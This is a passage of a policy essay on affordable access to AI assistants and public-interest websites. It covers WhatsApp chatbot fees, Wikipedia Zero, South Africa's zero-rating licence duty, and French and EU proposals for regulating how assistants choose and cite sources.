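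The terms are less clear about a service like the Sierra Leone chatbot, which deals only with school matters. Meta's October 2025 clause covers large language models and "similar technologies" as well as general-purpose assistants. Read literally, it could exclude the chatbot, which does nothing but use a model to answer teachers' questions. Meta's current wording suggests that the ban targets general-purpose assistants, and an education charity could argue that it offers teaching support, with AI only as the means. But the clause leaves the decision to Meta, so a charity would be wise to settle the question before training thousands of teachers to use such a service.

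The service now has to pay for most of its replies, even if Meta admits it. Under Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), each business number gets 1,000 free replies a month and is charged for every one after that. If the business has no payment method on file, Meta stops delivering its replies after the free ones. A single rate covers 40 African countries, including Sierra Leone. Nigeria has its own rate, which Arise News' *Meta to start charging businesses for WhatsApp customer service messages* (2026) put at around $0.0101 a message before the charge began.

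The teachers in the Sierra Leone study sent about 2,370 queries a month. At the Nigerian price, with one message per answer, the bill would be:

(2,370 − 1,000) × $0.0101 ≈ $14 a month

That is affordable for a pilot, but it is about 20 times the cost of running the model for the same answers (2,370 × $0.0003 ≈ $0.71). With 100,000 teachers asking questions at the same rate, delivery would cost about $5,100 a month and the model about $150.

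The charge also removes the chatbot's cost advantage over the web. Beyond the free allowance, delivery at the Nigerian price would raise the cost of a thousand answers from $0.30 to $10.40, compared with $2.41 for a thousand web pages. A chatbot stays cheaper than the web only if Meta charges less than about 0.21 cents a reply:

($2.41 − $0.30) ÷ 1,000 ≈ $0.0021

The chatbot's operator would pay this bill, not the teachers. WhatsApp remains much cheaper than SMS, at about $1 per 100 replies compared with a median of $5.33 for 100 short texts. A developer could reduce the bill by sending each answer as one long message, or avoid it by moving to Telegram or a lightweight website, if the teachers' data plans cover those.

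An authority in Africa or South Asia could borrow the Turkish wording, which covers both exclusion and fees in a single order. It would first have to show that WhatsApp is dominant in its own country, then enforce the order against a company that has so far absorbed Brazil's daily fine. It would also need to decide which services to protect. The European order makes replies free for general-purpose assistants, but Meta may treat a chatbot limited to school subjects as an ordinary business and charge it. If Sierra Leone copied the European order unchanged, ChatGPT could answer teachers on WhatsApp for free while the chatbot built for them paid for every reply above its monthly allowance.

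## Making public-interest content free, by choice or by law

Operators can use zero-rating for encyclopedias, clinics and schools instead of social networks or AI companies. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, persuaded operators to do this between 2012 and 2018. South Africa has made it a condition of operators' licences, with a deadline of 15 January 2027.

### Wikipedia Zero

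In November 2012 pupils at Sinenjongo High School, in a poor South African township, petitioned the country's phone operators to let people use Wikipedia without paying for data. The pupils used it for homework and could barely afford the data. One operator, MTN, agreed in February 2014 and joined Wikipedia Zero, a programme in which operators waived data charges for the Wikimedia Foundation's sites.

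The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia Zero and Net Neutrality* (2014) lists the program's main terms. The foundation and the operators did not pay each other, operators could not sell the free access as part of a limited bundle, and no operator got exclusive rights. The foundation also offered to work with other public-interest sites. Yana Welinder, one of its lawyers, wrote that the foundation had adopted ten such principles partly to deter companies from using Wikipedia Zero to introduce zero-rating on other terms.

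*Wikipedia Zero and net neutrality* (2014), by the digital rights group Access Now, argues that the foundation did compensate operators, by letting them use its famous trademarks. This is a good point about who can get such a deal, because a small encyclopedia in Hausa has no famous name to offer. Access Now also predicted that zero-rating would damage local services and cheap general data, but this is harder to assess for Wikipedia, which carries no advertising and competes with few businesses.

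Use was low compared with the number of people covered. In August 2014 the programme was available to about 350 million people in 29 countries and delivered 65 million free page views a month:

65 million ÷ 350 million ≈ 0.19 pages per person per month

That is about one page per person every five months. Many of those people probably had no phone that could open Wikipedia, and a small group may have read it often. The foundation told Devex, a development news site, that it kept too little data about readers to count them.

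### Films inside the encyclopedia

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported in 2016 that some people in Angola were using free access to upload films, music and games to Wikimedia's sites, sometimes disguising the files as pictures or PDFs. They shared the links in a 2,700-member Facebook group, which was also free to open through Free Basics.

The operator Unitel charged $2.50 for 50 megabytes, and the median salary was $720 a year, or $60 a month. At that price, downloading a 700-megabyte film would have cost $35, more than half a month's pay.

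Volunteer editors had to find and delete the files. They blocked large ranges of internet addresses from editing, which also shut out Angolans making ordinary contributions. Some editors suggested letting Wikipedia Zero users read but not edit or upload. The foundation ruled out blanket bans, but had no technical solution.

Honest contributors had a different problem. A commenter on the foundation's 2014 post asked how people could edit Wikipedia if they had to pay to open its sources. Anyone who wanted to check an article faced the same limit.

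### Why the foundation stopped

In February 2018 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it would sign no new partners and let existing agreements expire. By then it had worked with 97 operators in 72 countries that together reached more than 800 million people. The foundation's *Building for the future of Wikimedia with a new approach to partnerships* (2018) reports that adoption and interest had dropped significantly since 2016, and suggests that changes in the mobile industry and data prices were partly responsible. It gives no usage figures and does not mention net neutrality or the file sharing in Angola.

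The foundation had also found that many people outside North America and Europe did not know what Wikipedia was. A campaign in Iraq raised awareness by more than 30%, and one in Nigeria, with local film stars, introduced Wikipedia to more than 15 million people. Making a site free does little for people who have never heard of it, and the health and education sites that governments have since chosen could have the same problem.

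### Free sites during the pandemic

When schools closed in 2020, many governments asked operators to make educational and health sites free. Cullen International's *Role of zero rating offers* (2022), a study of 20 countries, found zero-rated content in all of them, but a legal duty to provide it in only three. Argentina required a basic plan for poor and retired people that included free access to WhatsApp and public websites. Colombia required free access to an educational site for some customers and to 20 listed websites for others. South Africa required operators to zero-rate local health and education sites that government departments had approved.

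Meta paid for the study and helped choose the countries, and the researchers left out places where zero-rating had played no role. The finding that all 20 countries had zero-rating therefore doesn't show how common it was worldwide. The study is more useful as a description of the laws.

In South Africa, the Internet Service Providers' Association (ISPA) managed free access to more than 1,200 websites, according to ITWeb's *ICASA streamlines applications for zero-rated content* (2026). Operators showed that they could zero-rate many sites when temporary pandemic rules required it, but the government later repealed those rules.

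### South Africa's licence duty

The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), the telecoms regulator, auctioned new mobile spectrum in 2022. Winning operators had to zero-rate government websites ending in .gov.za and all mobile content from public benefit organisations. ICASA's *Notice outlining the process for submitting applications* (2024) gives them 36 months from 15 January 2024 to do so.

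A public benefit organisation is a non-profit company, trust or association that the tax authority has registered as serving the public. It applies to ICASA, the public regulator, with a statement of up to 300 words on the good its site does. Facebook reviewed applications for Free Basics in a similar way, but here the regulator makes the final decision, and any group that meets the published conditions can apply.

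The conditions do not require operators to carry commercial services, or content and links that lead to other sites, for free. Approved sites must be on servers in South Africa and limit video to 480p. Each user can have up to 300 megabytes a day and 2 gigabytes a month, so someone who used the full daily amount would reach the monthly limit within a week. The daily limit is still ten times what Telkom gives its customers for Instagram.

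These rules treat publishers differently according to their legal status. A health department's page about a hospital qualifies, but a commercial newspaper's investigation of it does not. A non-profit newsroom could apply if it were registered as a public benefit organisation. People without paid data may therefore find the government's account much easier to reach than criticism of it.

### How far operators have complied

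Five months before the deadline, the major operators had zero-rated only 15 of the thousands of organisations that might qualify, or less than 1%, according to the DG Murray Trust, a foundation that campaigns for the zero-rating duty (Davison, 2026, *Deadline looms for mobile network operators’ zero-rating obligations*). Rain, a smaller operator, had zero-rated at least two dozen (Baldock, 2026, *Deadline looms for mobile network operators to implement their zero-rating obligations*). Both articles carry the same press release.

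Operators are not yet in breach, because the deadline has not passed. But they have had the spectrum for years, and the trust says they factored the cost of the duty into their bids. If so, the public has already paid for the free access through a lower auction price. News24 reported that spokespeople for Vodacom, Telkom and MTN blamed an earlier delay on unfinished talks with ICASA.

ICASA has been slow too. GCIS, the government's communication service, waited about nine months to hear back about its own application, according to its guide for other departments, *Applying for zero-rating of .gov.za websites*. ICASA opened an online portal for applications only in December 2026, according to TechCentral's *Icasa opens zero-rating portal six weeks before deadline* (2026). At the old speed, a charity that applied that week would get its answer in September 2027. The portal should shorten the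 wait, since applicants now fill in a single form and operators get the technical details in a standard format.

The trust complained in August that ICASA had not explained how it would enforce the deadline. Operators also have little reason to hurry before the deadline, because the requirement to activate an approved site within 14 working days starts only afterwards.

### Tunnelling

Operators' main practical objection is tunnelling, which disguises paid traffic as traffic to a free site. An operator recognises a free site by its internet address or by its name, which a phone usually sends unencrypted when it connects. A tunnelling app can send the free site's name while connecting to a different server, which then fetches a YouTube video, for example, and passes it to the phone. An operator that checks only the name does not charge for the video. The Angolan file sharing worked differently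 because the films were on Wikimedia's servers.

Checking the address as well makes tunnelling harder, unless the free site shares its address with others. This probably explains why ICASA rejects sites that use Cloudflare or similar services, which put many websites behind the same addresses. A small charity that relies on such a service for security has to change its hosting before it can apply.

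MTN told ICASA in 2021 that the pandemic rules had led to high levels of tunnelling, and that tutorials were easy to find on YouTube and Telegram. *MTN turns to AI to catch gigabyte thieves* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the company now uses AI to spot unusual usage, so it can act against one suspicious site without affecting the others. In BusinessLIVE's *Zero-rated online content for public benefit bodies hailed as breakthrough* (2022), an operator's spokeswoman attributed the fraud to "a tiny minority". A tiny minority could still account for high levels of tunnelling, because a few people watching video can use far more data than thousands reading about vaccines.

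MTN loses sales to tunnelling and published no figures with these claims, so the size of the problem is uncertain. ICASA's limit of 2 gigabytes a month also caps how much free data each user can get, if operators enforce it. A harsher rule lets an operator suspend free access to a site that tunnellers have abused and charge the usual rate until the problem is fixed. A patient could then lose free access to a clinic's page because other people used it for tunnelling.

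### A free allowance for any site

An operator could instead give everyone a small amount of free data for any site. Nobody would have to approve websites, and tunnelling would be pointless because all traffic would count against the same allowance. ISPA, which runs the new zero-rating portal, has called for free basic data for the poor, according to TechCentral's *Ispa asks if government still cares about the cost to communicate* (2026).

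There is little evidence of how people would use a small, permanent allowance of free data. Most of A4AI's respondents preferred limited access to the whole internet over a few free sites, but the question was hypothetical. Jio's free months in India included far more data than such an allowance would, and Facebook's Discover removed too many pictures and functions from websites to be a fair test.

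A trial that compared free access to approved sites with a general data allowance should measure how often people found health information or applied for jobs, as well as how much data they bought. People with the general allowance might use it up on WhatsApp and short videos and have none left when someone in the family fell ill. That would be their choice, and they might value a message from a relative more than a health page, but the risk of running out is the best argument for keeping some essential sites free as well.

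### Whether an AI assistant could qualify

ICASA's notice does not mention AI. Read literally, it excludes ChatGPT and Meta AI because they are commercial services. A charity's assistant could qualify if it ran on the charity's own website, on a server in South Africa. It is less clear whether that server could forward questions to a model abroad. The phone would exchange data only with the South African server, but ICASA could decide that the content came from abroad.

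A chatbot inside WhatsApp, like the one for teachers in Sierra Leone, would probably not qualify, because its messages travel through Meta's servers. A charity that moved its chatbot to a website would also avoid paying Meta for replies, but users would need a steadier connection.

Free carriage would mainly help people who have run out of data. It could also help with the problem the Wikimedia Foundation found, because a mother who asks an AI assistant about her baby's fever does not need to know which free site has the answer.

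She could check that answer for free only if the assistant drew on other approved sites. The government's guide also tells departments to remove unnecessary external links before they apply, so an assistant built to pass the review might show fewer sources, or none. A better assistant would answer from the pages of the health department and approved charities, and link to them so that she could read the originals for free. But with only 15 organisations on the major networks, it would have little to draw on beyond government sites.

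An assistant that searched the whole web would be more useful, but it would carry information from paid sites through a free one. Operators would have little reason to object to text, since at 8 kilobytes an answer, including app traffic, even the monthly limit of 2 gigabytes would cover about 260,000 answers. Publishers might object more, because users could read the substance of their articles for free but would have to pay to visit the sites.

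ICASA's review would not protect users from bad answers. Applicants describe their organisation, its purpose and its servers, and the annual audit checks whether the organisation still qualifies as a public benefit organisation. This keeps the regulator out of editorial decisions, which is sensible for ordinary websites. If an assistant gives medical advice, however, someone other than ICASA would have to test its answers in the languages people use.

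A neutral allowance would let people choose their own assistant and open its sources. If it were 200 megabytes a month, a tenth of ICASA's limit for approved sites, the heavy user in the earlier examples would use about 5 megabytes on 600 text answers. The rest would cover about 80 average web pages, enough to open a source for roughly one answer in eight. If pages used five times as much data, as they did when the Sierra Leone researchers loaded some by hand, it would cover only about 16.

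| For someone with no paid data | South Africa's duty | Free allowance for any site |
|---|---|---|
| Read an approved clinic's page | Free, up to 2 GB a month | Free until the allowance runs out |
| Use a charity's assistant | Free if ICASA approves its website | Free until the allowance runs out |
| Use ChatGPT | Not free | Free until the allowance runs out |
| Open a newspaper article that an answer cites | Not free if the newspaper is commercial | Free until the allowance runs out |

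A country could keep a few health and emergency sites free at all times and add a small general data allowance. Each megabyte of the general allowance would probably cost operators more in lost sales than a megabyte used on the free sites. South Africa attached its zero-rating duty to a spectrum auction, so operators could adjust their bids to the expected cost. A future auction could also require a general allowance, and ICASA could check that operators provide it by testing an ordinary SIM card, without approving any websites.

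## Extending openness rules to AI services

A free data allowance would let people choose their own assistant and open its sources, but it would not affect how the assistant picks those sources. The EU's net neutrality regulation does not cover this either, because its duties apply to internet providers. It prohibits an operator from slowing a newspaper's website, but it does not prohibit an AI company from offering an assistant that never cites the newspaper or that summarises its articles so fully that nobody visits the site.

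Arcep, which enforces the regulation in France, has looked beyond operators since 2017, first at phones and then at large platforms. It began studying generative AI in 2024 and published a report on it in January 2026. Its chair, Laure de La Raudière, compares an assistant to a newsagent who summarises the news and offers to book your train tickets. She asks how he decides what to show you and what contracts he has signed.

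The operators' duty to treat all traffic equally would not work for assistants. An operator can carry every page on the web, but an assistant that cites three to seven sources has to leave out almost every page. Arcep therefore offered six recommendations on choice, access and disclosure for public debate.

### Arcep's six recommendations

The first is to make an open internet an explicit aim of AI policy. This would not require anything of AI companies initially. Arcep wants more research, including a report that BEREC planned for 2026, and eventually an openness objective in EU digital laws. A 2023 European declaration on digital rights already supports a neutral internet and free choice in dealing with AI, but regulators cannot fine companies under it. Arcep also found too few indicators of how AI affects openness, so it would be hard to show that a company had fallen short.

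Second, Arcep wants open technical standards for how AI companies interact with websites. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers (programs that collect pages) should not access. AI companies would obey it and use separate crawlers for training, search and agents, so that a publisher could allow one use and refuse another. International standards bodies would write the rules, and the Data Act, an EU law that makes it easier to switch between cloud services, could support some of them. But robots.txt is only a request, and Arcep reports that some AI companies, or partners that collect pages for them, do not respect it. Publishers can see that a crawler visited, but not how the page was used afterwards.

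The third recommendation is fair terms for using other people's content. AI companies would pay for protected material, perhaps through a small charge each time a crawler collects a page. Copyright law could carry this duty, once lawmakers and courts settle how it applies to AI. The hardest part is the price. Suppose publishers charged a tenth of a cent a page, and an assistant collected four pages for each answer. For the heavy user in the earlier examples, the fees would be:

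600 answers × 4 pages × $0.001 = $2.40 a month

Web search can cost 0.4 cents an answer, about 13 times what it cost to run the model in the Sierra Leone study in 2024. A free service for poor users might stop searching the web to avoid this cost. Arcep sees the same risk for small AI developers and wants them to get terms they can afford.

Fourth, regulators should use the laws they already have. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Arcep wants the Commission to extend the act's rules on default settings, so that people could replace the assistant built into WhatsApp or Microsoft's office software. Rival assistants would also get access to gatekeepers' tools, such as their search engines. The Data Act could help users take their data to another assistant, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) could make the largest providers assess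 the risks they pose to freedom of expression. However, lawmakers wrote these laws for other services, so a regulator must first show that an assistant fits one of the categories the laws cover.

The fifth recommendation is to make assistants easier to test. Companies would give independent researchers data, models or measurements, beyond the technical documents that the EU's AI Act already requires. Researchers would need continuing access, because an audit goes out of date when the company changes its model. Public bodies could also demand openness when they buy AI services.

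Finally, Arcep wants to give users more control. An assistant would disclose its sources and any payment that influenced an answer. Users could turn off AI features, choose another company's assistant inside an app, and set the kinds of sources they prefer. Personalisation and saved chat histories would be off by default. The AI Act could support some of the disclosure, but Arcep suggests that users may need a new legal right to the settings. A regulator can easily see whether a setting exists, but must test whether it works. In PEReN's tests, asking for a particular kind of source made little difference.

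### The comparison with digital newsstands

Arcep's most concrete model comes from French press law. The Bichet Law of 1947, which now covers digital services, applies to digital newsstands, apps that each offer many newspapers and magazines. They must carry political and general news titles whose publishers ask to be included, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Services that use algorithms to rank news articles also have transparency duties.

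Arcep suggests that similar rules could apply to AI. A company whose assistant used news in its answers would have to offer fair terms to small regional papers as well as national ones, and explain how the assistant processes, ranks and cites their articles.

The comparison with digital newsstands works well for access, because in both cases readers reach political news through a private company, but it works less well for visibility. A newspaper in a newsstand appears under its own name, with its own front page, while a newspaper that an assistant can search may never appear in an answer. In PEReN's tests, assistants rarely cited even the AI companies' own media partners. A right to a contract might therefore bring a publisher money but few readers. The French duty to carry titles also covers only political and general news, so it would not help a Krio-language health site.

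French lawmakers have so far been reluctant to treat assistants as part of the media. *Sous-amendement n° AC24*, by the deputy Calvez, proposed counting AI agents in a measure of media influence, but it failed.

### What the French competition authority found

*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) is an opinion on AI agents from the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, which uses the term for assistants that can also carry out tasks. The authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative and heard from about forty parties. The opinion is advisory, so it doesn't require any company to change anything.

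The authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global sector in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic gained their shares without controlling every stage from computing to distribution. But newcomers now must compete with assistants built into products people already use, such as Copilot in Microsoft's office software, Gemini in Android and Meta AI in WhatsApp.

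Global market share is a poor measure of how much choice any one person has. Meta is not among the three market leaders, but Meta AI may be the only general-purpose assistant available to someone whose phone plan covers only WhatsApp.

The authority found that people often use several assistants, which makes it harder for one company to lock them in. However, an assistant that keeps a user's history can tailor its answers, and users cannot easily take that history elsewhere. A farmer who has described her soil, crops and past pests to one assistant would have to explain them again to another, even if trying the rival used almost no data. The authority wants users to be able to switch without losing much information or functionality.

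The authority also warned that companies gain power over demand by choosing the few sources and offers that an assistant's answer includes. It questioned whether their criteria are clear, objective and non-discriminatory, and whether advertising or partnerships could affect the results. French shopping sites currently get less than 5% of their traffic from assistants, but the authority reports that this share could reach nearly 25% by 2030.

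These figures are about shopping, as was the authority's own experiment, in which it asked agents 550 questions, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The inquiry also excluded the relationship between assistants and search engines, which matters more to people looking for news or health advice. The authority recommends enforcing existing law first, then using guidelines if new problems need a quick response. It prefers any new legislation to come from the EU.

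### Where EU law stands

The DMA applies only to the types of service it lists, which include virtual assistants. When the Commission reviewed the law in April 2026, it had designated 23 services, but no virtual assistants. The seven gatekeepers included Google's parent company and Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

*What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that many respondents to the consultation wanted wider rules for AI. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) did not need revision. The Commission promised to examine whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, and whether to update gatekeepers' duties. For now, the DMA covers AI features inside designated services such as Google Search. It also requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging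 services, but the Commission had to use competition law to get rival AI assistants onto WhatsApp.

In July 2026 the Commission made two binding decisions about Google. One requires it to give rival assistants free access to 11 Android features, including voice activation and the ability to act across apps. BTW Media reports that most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that rivals need certification for five features under a scheme Google runs, which gives Google back some discretion. The other decision requires Google to share anonymised search data, which chatbots that search the web can qualify to receive. The decisions could make it easier to compete with Gemini, but they don't govern which sources an assistant cites.

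The DSA comes closer to addressing that question. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the law's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including risks to media pluralism, and undergo independent audits. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to check this.

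The designation is less clear about answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If Stan is right, whether the rules cover a false statement could depend on whether ChatGPT searched first.

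### Objections and replies

Neither French authority proposes that assistants cite every site equally. One objection to such a duty is that an assistant has to select in order to answer. A mother asking about her baby's fever wants the most reliable advice, and equal citation would give her worse answers. A rule could instead ban hidden payments and unfair preference for a company's own services, while leaving the assistant free to judge relevance. A regulator would have to compare thousands of answers, as PEReN did, because nobody could tell from a single answer whether the assistant left out a page for being poor or for lack of a contract with its owner.

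The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) raised other objections in its comments to the French inquiry. It argues that new companies keep entering the market and attracting investment, and that assistants increasingly specialise. An assistant also gains less than a social network from having more users, because people do not join it to reach one another. ICLE therefore doubts that one company will take the whole market, and thinks existing competition law can deal with abuses.

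The Indian figures support only part of this argument. They show that a popular assistant can withstand a rival's giveaway, but not that a newcomer could displace ChatGPT. Competition may also do little to widen the range of sources assistants use, because users rarely know what an answer left out.

ICLE also warns that early rules could discourage companies from experimenting while they are still working out what to build. Several companies raised a related concern with the French authority, saying that compliance costs could favour established firms. The European Commission replies that the DMA puts no compliance costs on companies that are not gatekeepers. That is a good answer for rules with a size threshold, but a duty without one, such as having to pay every publisher, would be harder for a start-up to afford than for OpenAI or Google.

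ICLE points out that the DMA covers assistants built into gatekeepers' services but may miss a stand-alone assistant, however large it grows. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, wants the Commission to designate dominant assistants immediately. ICLE accepts that waiting has risks too, because harmful conduct could become entrenched. The case for waiting is strongest for payment schemes, because these could lock in today's business models. It is weaker for requiring providers to disclose paid influence and let users move their data, since these rules would cost large providers relatively little and would be easy to change later.

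### What a small regulator could do

A regulator in Freetown or Lusaka may have few specialists and no local OpenAI or Google office to inspect, but it has power over the phone operators it licenses. The table gives a rough assessment of which measures could work there.

| Measure | What it would take | Prospects without a local office |
|---|---|---|
| Test assistants and publish the results | Local-language speakers and a few weeks' work | Good |
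| Set conditions for operators' AI offers | Existing powers over operators | Good |
| Require openness in government contracts | A contract the company wants | Fair |
| Require user settings and data transfer | The company's cooperation | Poor, unless it makes the change worldwide |
| Inspect how an assistant ranks sources | Access to internal systems | Poor |
| Set fair payments for publishers | Power to make a foreign company negotiate | Poor |

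A regulator could start with a small test, putting 100 questions about health, prices and public services to three assistants in three languages. Checking the 900 answers at five minutes each would take 75 hours, or about two weeks for one person. The regulator could use the results to warn users about weak subjects and help ministries decide which service to buy, but the results would not force a company to fix anything.

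Conditions on operators would have more force. A regulator could require an operator that sells an AI service to publish its admission criteria, disclose payments from AI companies, and let customers choose among several assistants. These conditions would suit a service like AfriGPT, where the operator chooses the model, but would not cover an assistant that people download themselves.

Small countries may get some benefits from European rules without passing their own laws. Published audits of ChatGPT could reveal faults that affect users everywhere, although a European study may not test Krio or Hausa. Product changes made for Europe are less certain to reach other countries. Meta, for example, has limited rival assistants' access to WhatsApp to places where the law requires it.

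Other regions have taken up parts of the same agenda. Japan has adopted a law against unfair practices by digital platforms, according to the Commission's review. In India, a disclosure proposal in the Mint article on telecom bundles closely resembles Arcep's. Brazil's WhatsApp order is the closest Latin American counterpart, though it governs which assistants may enter an app, not which sources they use. Even Brazil, a much larger market than Sierra Leone, had not stopped Meta's charges by mid-October.
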